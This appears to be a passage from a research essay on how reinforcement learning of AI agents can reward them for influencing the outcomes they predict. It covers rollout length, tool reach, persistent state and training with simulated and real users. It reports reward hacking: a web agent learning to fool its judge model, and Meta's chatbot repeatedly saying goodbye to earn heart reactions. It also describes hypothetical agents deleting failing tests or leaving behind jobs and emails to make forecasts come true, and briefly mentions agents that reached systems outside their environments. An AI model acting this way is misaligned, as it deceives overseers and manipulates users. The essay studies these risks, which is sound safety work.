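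Training runs can grow longer because compaction fails. In one of the training runs behind *T1* (2026), a terminal agent, 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of a mismatched length setting. The agents forgot what they had done and repeated it, and the average rose from 22 turns to 30. SkyRL-Agent had a similar increase, from 18 turns to 25, but Cao and colleagues attribute it to the agent learning to search more. An increase in turns therefore doesn't establish that a model has learned to pursue longer plans.

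### METR's time horizon measures something else

The best-known measure of the growth of AI agents is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The latest value within the range that METR considers reliable is about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for the newer Claude Mythos Preview. It says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

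A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about 12 hours. The model might finish one in 40 minutes, or it might take longer than the person. Its horizon can also rise while its rollouts stay the same length, because it makes fewer mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes human task time as a measure of how demanding a task is, and distinguishes it from the length of an actual run. Runs can be long even when each decision is simple, as on the Vending-Bench benchmark, where some exceed 20 million tokens.

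METR also measures finished models in evaluations, which give no reward. The doubling time of its horizon, about seven months since 2019 and shorter in recent years, therefore can't be used as the growth rate of the resolution window. The horizon is more informative about reach, because a model that can do a skilled person's day of work has more ways to change an outcome within a two-hour rollout than one that can do only ten minutes of it.

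### How much more fits inside the window

A run of T turns contains T(T − 1)/2 pairs of one output and the state of the environment at a later turn. A single answer has none, a run of 50 turns has 1,225, and a run of 100 turns has 4,950, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number. In each pair, the model's output could have changed the environment in a way that later affects its reward.

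In most of these pairs, the earlier action won't affect the result of the later one. Reading a file, for instance, doesn't change the result of a later test. The agent that made two external changes in 98 actions had 4,753 pairs. Even if those changes had been its first two actions, only 193 pairs, about 4%, would have started with one of them.

The whole run also usually gets only one reward. In a 100-turn run, that reward covers 4,950 possible routes by which an earlier turn could affect a later one. Longer runs therefore give the model many more opportunities to influence outcomes, but they make it harder to identify during training which of those opportunities worked.

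Clock time requires a different estimate, because the number of outcomes inside the window depends on how quickly they resolve. As an illustration, suppose that resolution times were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to one year, so that as many outcomes resolved between one and ten minutes as between ten and a hundred. Then 13% of outcomes would resolve within a 10-second rollout, 33% within a five-minute rollout, and 51% within a two-hour rollout. Each doubling of rollout length would add four percentage points.

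These figures apply to a forecast written at the start of a rollout, and later forecasts have less time left. If an agent spaced its forecasts evenly over a two-hour rollout, the share would average about 46%.

Under this assumption, much of the change has already happened. Lengthening a rollout from 10 seconds to two hours adds 38 points, whereas KLong's increase from two hours to six hours adds only 6 more. A rollout would have to last about 12 days to reach 80%.

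Nobody has shown that the outcomes in training tasks follow such a distribution, and they probably cluster around certain durations. Test suites mostly resolve within minutes, while the questions in FutureWorld resolve the next day. A six-hour rollout might cover nearly every outcome a coding agent is asked about, but it would cover hardly any of FutureWorld's. The estimate also counts outcomes that the agent can't affect.

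### What keeps rollouts short

The most immediate obstacle is the computing time that long rollouts need. When Yang and colleagues increased the context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, producing the rollouts took up more than 90% of each training step. They then cut rollouts into chunks and compressed the history, which made training about twice as fast with nearly the same results. Developers can use that speed to run more turns, but the same work now takes half as long, which leaves less time for outside events to resolve. In the illustration above, this lowers the result by four percentage points.

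Comparing rollouts in groups adds delays, because the trainer can't compute any advantage in a group until its slowest rollout has a score. Environment failures also slow training. Gao and colleagues found that sandbox timeouts raised the average training step from 366 seconds to 513, and that failures occurred about once every ten steps in their production system.

Long rollouts also make the training signal noisier. If an agent fails after 100 turns, a policy gradient penalises every token, including those from useful early steps. Many training programs average over tokens rather than rollouts, which gives long failures more weight than short ones. Hu and colleagues average within each rollout first, so a long failure counts no more than a short one.

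Successes also become rarer as tasks get longer. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified task in which every step has to be right. It finds that if the agent trains directly on the full task, with a reward only at the end, the number of rollouts needed per update grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 10 steps in about 60% of its attempts, but 100 steps in about 0.6%.

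Under GRPO, a group in which every rollout fails gives no training signal when the reward is 0 or 1. With eight rollouts per group, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is 98% for the 10-step task above and under 5% for the 100-step task. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that this explains much of the apparent difficulty of long tasks, and that developers can overcome it by sampling more. For a task with a 5% success rate, moving from 8 rollouts to 32 raises the chance of a mixed group from 34% to 81%. The method, which also includes measures to keep training stable, brought a 14-billion-parameter model to the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks that take dozens of turns. But 32 rollouts of six hours each would take a lot of compute, and for the 100-step task, with its 0.6% success rate, the chance of a mixed group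 would still be only about 17%.

Adding a forecast to the task changes this. Suppose all eight rollouts fail, but each also states a probability of success and has its Brier score subtracted from its reward. The forecasts differ, so the rewards differ, and the most pessimistic rollout gets the largest advantage. On tasks too long for the agent, the forecasting reward would be the only source of learning, and nothing in such a group would offset the incentive to forecast failure and give up.

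Some developers avoid waiting for the end of a rollout by training a critic, a second model that estimates how well the run will turn out. Chengxi Taylor recommends this for very long tasks, although the critic's estimates may be biased. The trainer can then update the weights before the actual outcome is known, which shortens the resolution window. In that update, an agent could gain only from work the critic rated highly at the time, not from the real result of its later work.

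Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of task length on training in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways, so the team built tasks that required the same rules and reasoning and differed only in the number of actions. Increasing that number was enough to make training severely unstable. The team attributes this to the difficulty of finding successful sequences of actions and of working out which actions contributed to success.

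*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that reducing the number of decisions restored stability in training. Two methods worked on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation: macro actions, which bundle several steps into one, and subgoals, which break up the task. Agents trained on shorter versions of the tasks often handled longer ones without further training, so a short training horizon doesn't guarantee that a model's learned behaviour will be limited to tasks of that length.

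Macro actions and subgoals would affect predictions differently. If a coding agent can edit a file, run the tests and read the results in a single macro action, it makes fewer decisions, but the tests take just as long and still finish before the reward. Macro actions therefore make training more stable without closing the resolution window. Subgoals shorten the window only if the trainer fixes a separate reward when the agent reaches each one and doesn't add a later reward for the whole task.

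## Tools, shared services and state that outlasts a rollout

The extra time in a longer rollout matters only for outcomes the agent can change, and those depend on what its tools can write to. Any changes it makes can also affect later rollouts unless someone undoes them first.

### Environments ranked by reach

*Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) describes an environment as a set of states and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The agent sees part of the new state and acts again. In these terms, an outcome is within the agent's reach if the agent's choice of action changes its probability. Yuan and colleagues train agents for up to 15 steps in SciWorld, a text-based world of school science experiments. An agent there can change whether a simulated circuit has power, but it can't change anything outside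 the simulation.

Models trained without tools can affect the least. InstructGPT could only write its answer, and OpenAI had no environment to reset. The only outcomes such a model can both change and be scored on are facts about its answer. For example, if asked to predict the length of its own essay, it can predict 200 words and then write 200 words.

Read-only search adds very little to what an agent can affect. The agents in FutureWorld can send queries and read the results, so they can influence what their next search turns up but not the events they forecast. Whether a browser is read-only depends on the website. WebArena is a collection of self-hosted copies of common kinds of site, which developers use to test and train web agents. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new system for running these sites and tests it on the shop, the content manager and the GitLab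 code host, because agents change data on those servers. It leaves out the map and the encyclopedia, where agents only read.

A private sandbox, such as one of KLong's disposable sandboxes, gives the agent files and running programs to change. The agent can affect whether a test passes, how long a program takes to run and whether a server is still up at the end, and a grader can check all of these before the trainer deletes the sandbox. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for resuming agent training after a machine fails, divides the sandbox's state into the file system and the runtime, meaning the running programs. To resume a rollout properly, the trainer has to restore both, along with the matching text log.

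Simulated companies and websites add customers, orders and colleagues. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trains agents in a fictional online computer-parts retailer with more than 2,500 entities of 14 types, such as orders, support tickets and warranty policies. Some of the agent's 23 tools only search, while others update a ticket's status or process a return. An agent asked to forecast whether a ticket will be closed by the end of the task could therefore make a forecast of "yes" come true by closing the ticket itself. The company comes as one software package that a developer can start afresh. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which uses the same company for evaluation, describes it as an isolated environment with controlled state.

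Zhang and colleagues note that in simulated web environments like those they survey, pages change only in response to the agent's actions, so a forecast about a change to a page is a forecast about the agent's own behaviour. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark rather than a training environment, the agent sets prices, advertising budgets and server capacity for a simulated firm, but the firm's sales also depend on competitors and an economy that the agent can't observe directly.

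The agent in CEO-Bench also calls a function to advance the simulation by a week, so a forecast of next quarter's sales can resolve after 13 calls. In a real firm, the agent would have to wait three months. If a developer trained on an interface like this, even a short rollout could contain outcomes that take months or years in the real world.

A simulated environment can also include people played by language models. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on an earlier benchmark, TheAgentCompany, in which language models play the employees of a small software firm and the agent can message them in a chat program. Telling a simulated colleague "this release will be late" might make it late, much as the navigation app causes a traffic jam. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model writes the replies of all the tools and also computes the reward,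 so the agent's words directly reach both the simulated world and the grader. Such a simulator may accept an action that ordinary software would reject.

Actions on shared live services can have the furthest-reaching effects beyond a rollout. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model with four billion parameters on real websites. The model's 13 browser tools let it click, type, drag and open pages, and the main training run sent about 54,000 rollouts to the open web. Each rollout gets its own isolated browser, so old cookies and crashes don't affect other rollouts. A developer can reset the browser but not the websites, which other people run. Most of the tasks involve finding products or information, so the agent has little reason to change anything on a site. Its tools would still let it fill a shopping cart or submit a form, and the grader could see the result on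 the screen.

That grader is a second model that reads the agent's final answer, the last three screenshots and the list of actions. The agent can also influence this verdict. When Yang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model with eight billion parameters as the judge, rewards in training went up but success on a separate benchmark was much lower. The agent had learned to produce runs that the judge marked as successful, whether or not it had done the task. Using the same judge to score a forecast of "I will complete this task" would have the same weakness.

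| Environment | Example | What the agent can write to | What the developer resets | Outcomes it could change and be scored on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | InstructGPT | its own answer | nothing to reset | the length or content of the answer |
| Read-only search | FutureWorld | search queries | nothing to reset | what its next search returns |
| Private sandbox | KLong | files and running programs | the whole sandbox | test results, running times |
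| Simulated company | Corecraft | tickets, returns and other records | the whole company | whether a ticket is closed |
| Shared live services | OpenWebRL | anything a visitor to the site can change | the browser, but not the site | the contents of a cart, whether a form goes through |

The table describes only the reach that developers intended. In 2026, laboratories disclosed that agents had reached systems outside their intended environments.

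Training on the live web is still the exception. Yang and colleagues compare 13 methods for training web agents and list a training environment for eight of them. Three of the eight use the open web, and the others use simulated sites, self-hosted copies or a sandboxed computer. Training on the live web also doesn't require long rollouts. OpenWebRL allowed at most 30 steps, and the average fell from 14.0 to 8.9 during training as the agent became more efficient. KLong's rollouts, by contrast, lasted up to six hours but ran in a sandbox that its developers then discarded.

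Group-relative training compares the rewards of rollouts on the same task, so it matters which outcomes those rollouts share on a live site. OpenWebRL runs five rollouts on each task, each with its own browser. Forecasts of what their own carts will contain have separate outcomes, but forecasts of whether the shop will sell out of an item share one. If all five rollouts made the same forecast about the item, they would get the same score, so none would have an incentive to buy the last one to make the forecast come true.

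### What a reset costs

Resetting a website properly means restoring its server as well as the browser. When Lu and colleagues ran the WebArena shop in Docker, a standard tool for running packaged software, each copy took nine seconds to start and used 6.8 gigabytes of storage. Giving every rollout its own copy therefore takes a lot of time and storage. An earlier system, WebAgent-R1, let several agents use the same server during training, but Lu and colleagues warn that this can cause interference and make training unstable. For example, one agent might change an order that another is trying to look up.

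The system gives each agent a private copy that stores only the blocks of data the agent changes. Start-up takes 1.8 seconds and storage falls to 28 megabytes per copy, so one machine can run more than 200 at once. A four-billion-parameter model trained with the system reached 57.3% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for WebAgent-R1. The two also used different base models and interfaces, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of isolation alone.

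To make training stable and repeatable, *Weblica* (2026) replaces live sites with stored web traffic from real ones and additional interactive sites written by a language model. The paper acknowledges that stored copies give only a partial view of the live web, and that its tasks don't involve memory across sessions.

### Ways for one rollout to affect the next

Persistent state is anything a rollout changes that is still changed when a later rollout begins. The most obvious example is a memory file in which an agent leaves notes for later rollouts. If one note forecasts that "the database migration will finish by Friday", a later rollout can read the forecast, which it would not otherwise know about, and work to make it true.

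One rollout can affect a later one through a repository, the shared store of a program's code, even if no one reads a message. Suppose an agent in one rollout deletes a test that often fails. If the next rollout starts from the changed code, the agent's forecast that all tests will pass is more likely to be right. A scheduled job in the repository can also keep running after the agent that wrote it has stopped.

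Accounts on live services keep orders, posts and settings on servers that the trainer doesn't control. An isolated browser removes the agent's cookies, but a product review posted in one rollout would still be on the site during the next. The same problem can arise when a trainer resumes an interrupted rollout. If an agent sends an email and its machine then crashes, the trainer can restore the sandbox to an earlier point but can't unsend the email, and the restored agent might send it again. *Belayer* excludes writable remote services from its guarantee.

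Other agents can also carry effects between rollouts. On WebAgent-R1's shared server, for example, one agent's changes could become part of another's starting point. The simulated company in *MiniCorp* (2026) could combine all these ways of carrying effects. It runs continuously and accumulates messages, emails, meeting records, tickets and documents. If successive training rollouts took place in the same company without a reset, each would inherit the effects of all the earlier ones.

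MiniCorp can also save a checkpoint and replay it with different decisions. A developer could use this to measure outcome influence directly, by having an agent announce a 30% forecast in some replays of one checkpoint and a 70% forecast in others, then comparing how often the event happens.

But training doesn't necessarily reward an action for its effect on the next rollout. As with the gift to the next day's agent, a plain policy gradient doesn't reward an agent for leaving a note that helps the next run, provided that the update treats any inherited note as part of the model's input. If the trainer omits the inherited note from the text it uses to compute the update, runs that inherit helpful notes might also tend to write them, and the update would wrongly credit the benefit of the inherited notes to writing new ones.

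### Krueger's test of giving up reward

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested which learning methods teach an agent to give up reward so that its successor gains. Their task is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. In each round, it either cooperates or defects, without seeing what it did in the round before. The reward depends on both moves:

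| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to an agent's reward in the current round and subtracts a full point in the next, so an agent averages −1/2 if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. The researchers set every agent's basic learning rule to count only the current round's reward. They wanted to know whether the agents would defect, as this setting suggests, or learn to cooperate anyway.

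The policy gradient method, REINFORCE, almost always learned to defect, as the argument about the gift would predict.

Population-based training gave a different result. This method trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. The team tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, with REINFORCE still training each agent. Large populations often learned to cooperate when replacements were frequent. Less frequent replacement means fewer rounds of selection, and a small population is less likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent.

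Cooperation can win even if selection is based on only one round. Suppose one of five cooperating agents starts to defect. It earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the method replaces one of them with a copy of it. In the next round, the original defector earns −1/2, the lowest of the five. Its copy earns 1/2 because it took over a place where the last move was cooperation. By the round after that, both are defecting after a defection, so both earn −1/2 and the method starts replacing them with cooperators.

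The team identified two separate mechanisms behind these results. To isolate the effect of a longer time span, they replaced the copying step with a second REINFORCE process, which adjusted the agents to raise their total reward across rounds. The agents learned to cooperate, but only when the total covered more than one round. So a policy gradient does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. If a trainer credits two rollouts with their combined reward, the agent can learn to act in the first in ways that raise reward in the second.

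The other mechanism is correlation, which the researchers isolated using Q-learning. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, about 80–90% in the runs they plotted. The cooperation persisted when they extended some experiments from 3,000 rounds to 50,000. Every agent learned to defect unless they gave it a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting and had it start as if it had just cooperated.

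In the cooperative runs, the estimated reward was about −0.07 for both actions. Under the reward table, cooperating earns 0 after a cooperation and −1 after a defection, so an average of −0.07 means that 7% of cooperations followed a defection. Defecting earns 1/2 after a cooperation and −1/2 after a defection, so the same average means that 57% of defections followed another defection. These figures imply that the agent cooperated 86% of the time, which fits the observed range. Defecting looked worse than it was because the agent tended to defect several times in a row, and every defection after the first in a series earned −1/2.

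Krueger and colleagues also built a version of the test for prediction. A system predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best forecast for each is zero. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to the current loss, but it removes the randomness from the other number in the next round, so that number becomes perfectly predictable. Systems given ordinary training learned to predict zero for both. Population-based training with many learners often produced systems that predicted more than 0.5 for one number to make the other predictable.

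The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every round, so an agent's cooperation benefits the next agent in that copy instead of itself. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although the rate still reached 20% with ten agents and selection after every round. With swapping, no Q-learning agent learned to cooperate most of the time. Swapping did not help in the team's simulated news recommender, where population-based training produced more accurate predictions and larger changes in the simulated users.

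These agents were tiny; in the prisoner's dilemma, REINFORCE adjusted a single number that set the probability of defecting. The experiments show that a training method can reward effects beyond the round it is supposed to score, but they can't show how often this happens in language models. The REINFORCE result is the most relevant because agentic training mostly uses policy gradients, and it is reassuring as long as each reward is credited only to the rollout that produced it.

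### Resets and the selection of models

Resetting the environment removes the opportunity. In Krueger's task, a reset would start every round in the same row of the table. Cooperating would then lose half a point and gain nothing later, so it would have no advantage under either Q-learning or population-based training. For a coding agent, a fresh copy of the repository has the same effect, because a test deleted in one rollout is back in place for the next.

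This protection ends if developers later compare models in an environment that they do not reset. Suppose a company trains ten versions of an agent in disposable sandboxes. It then runs each one for a month on its own long-lived repository and keeps the version with the best total score. This final choice rewards agents for helping their successors, even though no training update did. A version that writes clear documentation in the first week may win because its own later runs benefit. If the score includes forecast accuracy, a version may also win by leaving behind scripts that make its forecasts come true.

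The model's weights also persist across resets. An agent's behaviour in one rollout affects the weight update and therefore how the model behaves in the next rollout, even if the environment is identical. In principle, population-based training could favour models whose behaviour early in training leads to higher scores later.

This kind of selection is probably much weaker than training. In Krueger's experiments, it needed large populations and frequent replacement, whereas a developer choosing once among ten finished models can select only from differences that already exist. But developers repeat this process over many generations of models, and each choice can reflect months of accumulated effects.

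### Silver and Sutton's streams of experience

Some prominent reinforcement-learning researchers want training to reward long-term consequences. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from long, continuous streams of interaction with the world. They say that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the high-quality human text in mathematics, coding and science, and that imitation alone can't produce knowledge people don't already have.

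"Welcome to the Era of Experience" objects to rewards based on human judgement because the judge usually scores an action before seeing its consequences, so an agent can't learn a strategy that works better than the judge expects. The paper instead proposes grounded rewards, which come from measured effects in the world. A health assistant's reward might combine a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's might use exam results. People can still provide a grounded reward by reporting what happened to them, such as that a cake they ate tasted good. An expert's approval of the recipe in advance would not be grounded.

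The agent would also keep its experience over months or years. In their view, an agent that starts over with each conversation can't learn to accept a short-term loss for a benefit that comes much later. They would let users adjust the reward over time by reporting their satisfaction, which could correct a badly chosen measure before it did much damage.

The best example of learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by interacting with proof-checking software. This supports their claim that a system can go beyond human examples, but it is weaker evidence for learning over long streams of experience, because the software checks each proof quickly and exactly. A health assistant that waited three months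 for each result would get four results per user per year. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning systems did not move from closed simulations to open-ended problems, and they expect the pace of real-world experiments to naturally slow AI progress.

The proposal would extend the resolution window to months and let the agent affect a user's daily life. It would also require learning methods that credit early actions for late results. Silver and Sutton see this as the purpose of the design, and they recognise that it leaves people fewer opportunities to intervene. They also want agents to predict the effects of their own actions, such as how a gym recommendation would change a user's heart rate. The agent would use these predictions for planning, but its reward would come from the heart rate, not from predicting it correctly. If a developer added a reward for accuracy,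 the agent could gain by steering the user towards whatever it had forecast.

Since 2025, developers have built several parts of this proposal separately. OpenWebRL trains on live websites, but for at most 30 steps at a time and with a model as the judge. FutureWorld takes its rewards from real events, but its agents can only search. MiniCorp runs continuously, but its customers and markets are simulated. *MiniCorp* warns of "simulator overfitting", in which agents learn patterns that exist only in the simulation. An agent could likewise learn to influence outcomes in ways that work on simulated customers but fail on real ones.

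Silver has also founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe its goal as a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, without pre-training. They work for Sequoia, which has invested in the company, and their announcement describes an ambition rather than a working system.

Much of the published work has moved towards simulated worlds that developers can copy and reset. These are cheaper than the real world, give more repeatable results, and limit what an agent can leave behind.

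### How reach and persistence widen the window

Developers can lengthen rollouts gradually, but an agent's reach grows in jumps when they add tools. A Corecraft agent with only search tools can't change any ticket. If the developer adds a tool that updates a ticket's status, the agent can immediately change the status of every ticket the tool covers, even in a rollout of the same length.

Suppose resolution times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the earlier illustration. An agent forecasts 1,000 outcomes at the start of a two-hour rollout, and its tools can affect 2% of them, regardless of how fast they resolve. About 510 resolve before the rollout ends, and the agent can affect about 10 of those. Extending the rollout to six hours raises this to about 12. Adding an email tool that lets the agent affect 10% of outcomes raises it to about 51 in the original two hours. These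 percentages are invented, but whenever an agent can affect only a small share of outcomes, one new tool can matter more than several more hours.

Persistent state can extend the incentivized episode beyond the end of the rollout. Suppose the agent works for two hours and the trainer scores its forecasts a week later. In the same illustration, about 77% of outcomes would resolve before the reward instead of 51%. The agent has stopped acting by then, but a scheduled job it wrote may still be running, and people may be acting on an email it sent. If the job or email makes a forecast come true, an ordinary policy gradient reinforces the rollout that produced it and the forecast. This needs no outer loop, because the late reward still goes to that rollout.

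Deleting the sandbox after two hours would stop the job but wouldn't recall the email.

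## Users inside the episode

An agent's email can affect the agent's reward if the trainer scores what the reader does next. This could not happen in InstructGPT's training, because nobody received the letters it wrote. By 2026, some developers were training models in conversation with language models that played users. Others scored a model's output by the message that followed it, or retrained a model on how people used a live product.

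Users, unlike files, extend what an agent can influence. People often reply within minutes, so even a short episode can include their replies, and almost anything the agent writes could change what they say. If the agent predicts what a user will say, accept or decide, it is predicting an outcome that its own words help cause.

### Simulated users in rollouts

*CollabLLM* (2025) rewards a response for the conversation it is likely to lead to. After each response, a simulation generates possible continuations, and a scoring function rates each whole conversation against the user's goal. The reward is therefore an estimate of how well the conversation will go, and as with the simulated futures in *RLHS*, what later happens to a real user doesn't affect it.

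*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent through whole conversations with a simulated user, each up to 16 turns long. It includes eight environments and uses five of them for training, with GRPO. Qwen3-32B, an off-the-shelf language model, plays the user and isn't updated during training. In the travel environment, the agent has to find out the user's preferences, and its reward depends on choosing the right options.

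PersuadeGym, another of these environments, rewards the agent for changing a simulated user's opinion. The user starts out strongly agreeing with a controversial statement. After each of the agent's arguments, the user reports its stance on a seven-level scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The agent earns one sixth of a point for each level it moves the user towards disagreement, and nothing if the user stays put or moves back.

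A four-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 in PersuadeGym before training, which means it moved the user about 2.4 levels. The best trained version scored 0.58, or about 3.5 levels, while versions trained with other reward settings improved by less than half a level. If the agent also had to forecast the user's final stance, its reward would depend on predicting an outcome it was being trained to change.

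Qian and colleagues also compared ways of assigning credit to individual turns. Training collapsed when each turn got only its own reward, because many useful turns, such as clarifying questions, get no reward directly but can improve later answers. The best method gave every turn in a conversation the same credit, based on a total that weighted early successes more than late ones. Developers therefore have a practical reason to reward a message for what the user does several turns later.

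MUA-RL, another system from 2025, also places a simulated user inside each rollout. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that the reward in such systems comes from the final state of a database or simulated world. A customer-service agent succeeds if it has changed the right booking, whether or not the user sounds pleased. The user still affects the reward, because the agent may need the user's preferences or permission before making the change.

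Language models are often too easy to deal with when they play users. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports one agent's results on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with real people, but in 82% to 84% when one of three leading commercial models played the user. With two smaller models as users, its success rate was about 48%. With simulators trained for the role, its success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real people.

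MIMESIS, which Meta published in October 2026, is a simulator of this kind. Its training data include human conversations and people's reports of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. The team also trained it to show 13 behaviours they had found in real conversations, such as keeping some criteria hidden, gradually changing the requirements, and refusing to clarify a request. They then froze the simulator and trained agents in conversation with it, rewarding them for completing the task.

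Agents that trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5 on average when nine other simulators played the user, compared with 26.1 for agents that trained with GPT-5.5. Since all nine are language models, the comparison doesn't establish that the agents also became better at helping people.

The average rose to 31.1 when Phan and colleagues also used the simulator's private thoughts about each reply. A coaching model reads the thought and the user's next message, then writes a note on how the agent could have done better. Training gives more weight to the words in the agent's reply that this note makes more likely. So the simulated user's opinion of the agent affects the update even if the user never expresses it. The team points out that these thoughts are generated text rather than observations of what a person thinks.

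Freezing the simulator works like a reset because the next rollout starts with a user who hasn't heard any of the agent's arguments. But a real user remembers them and may still hold a changed opinion a month later.

Qian and colleagues tested two of their trained models with real people in two guessing games. In one, the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of. The larger model succeeded 78% of the time with people, compared with 56% with a simulated user. People treated the game as a joint effort and gave helpful hints, whereas the simulator mostly answered yes, no or maybe. The test took place after training, so people's replies did not affect the models.

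### Rewards from the next message

A next-state signal is a reward that the trainer derives from what the user or environment does right after an output. If a user writes "no, I meant the other file", the trainer can infer that the last action was wrong without asking anyone for a rating.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for user feedback in a collection of over a million real conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the users' messages repeated a request with feedback, for instance by asking for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise. Their method, RLHI, uses these messages for training without converting them into a numerical reward. A model rewrites the criticised answer to match the user's follow-up, and training makes the rewrite more likely than the original. In a second version, a reward model ranks several possible answers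 using a summary of that user's past preferences.

The people in these conversations were replying to ChatGPT, but the team trained a Llama model. Users had written their follow-ups before its training began, so Llama couldn't have influenced them. It could learn what users tend to object to, but training couldn't reward it for changing what a user said next. Training could reward that influence if a developer applied the method continuously to a live model, which is the direction Jin and colleagues favour.

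*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects the training program to a live agent working on the user's own computer. A judge model scores each turn using what happened next, such as the user's reply or a tool's output. The score is +1 if the turn seems to have gone well, −1 if it seems to have gone badly, and 0 if the evidence is unclear. The judge scores each turn several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward for that turn.

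Some replies also contain instructions. If the user writes that the agent should have checked the file first, the judge turns this into a short hint. The trainer compares the probability the model gives each word with and without the hint, and moves the model towards the probabilities it gave with the hint. Many replies contain no usable hint, so Wang and colleagues combine both kinds of signal.

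The users in the tests of personal agents were simulated. One played a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written and who objected to bold text and numbered lists. The others played a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. A preference counted as learned once the agent's first reply satisfied it in three sessions in a row. This took about 10 sessions on average when all three users shared a model, and 15 when each had a separate one. With the votes alone and a shared model, it took about 14.

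These results show how quickly the method can fit preferences that researchers gave to a simulator, but not whether real users would be more satisfied or whether their preferences would stay the same while the agent adapted to them.

The resolution window for this kind of vote closes when the next message or tool result arrives. But the user's next message is what the agent can most easily influence, so a polite excuse may earn the same vote as a finished task.

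Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by rewarding the agent for the user's reactions as well as for completing the task. Their simulated user privately labels what each of its messages does. The agent's preceding stretch of work gets +1 if the user confirms something, closes the conversation or supplies information the agent asked for, −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes its mind, and 0 if the reply is vague. The trainer compares task results and reactions across rollouts, and gives the reactions half the weight of the task results.

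Suppose two of four rollouts complete the task, and at one point two of the four users react well and two react badly. Work in a failed rollout gets −1 for the outcome, but a part that the user reacted well to gets −0.5 overall. If all four rollouts fail, the outcome reward cancels out and that part gets +0.5. The user's reaction may then be the only thing the agent learns from, as with a forecasting reward.

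Compared with training on task results alone, the method raised average success across nine customer-service tests from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. In a smaller test, randomly swapping positive and negative reactions removed the gain, so the content of the reactions seems to matter. But the scoring also gives an agent an incentive to discourage questions and second thoughts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a user may change their mind for reasons unrelated to the agent. They limit the weight of the reactions partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

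### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta's chatbot is an early example with real users. People can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to the chatbot's messages, and they do so for about one in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million past messages to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot using this prediction and rewards for helpfulness and safety, changing only how much weight the prediction had.

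Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users assigned to it at random. A moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The highest weight raised it by 28%, or roughly 280 more hearts per million messages.

During training, rewards came from a network rather than from the live users. As with InstructGPT, the network scored each answer immediately. It had learned from past reactions to associate goodbyes with hearts, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the highest weight, which sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who hadn't finished. Both modified versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

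### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a program for writing software, and its Tab feature predicts what a programmer will do next. If Tab is confident enough, it displays the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor's developer trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and it takes the company 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect enough data for the next update.

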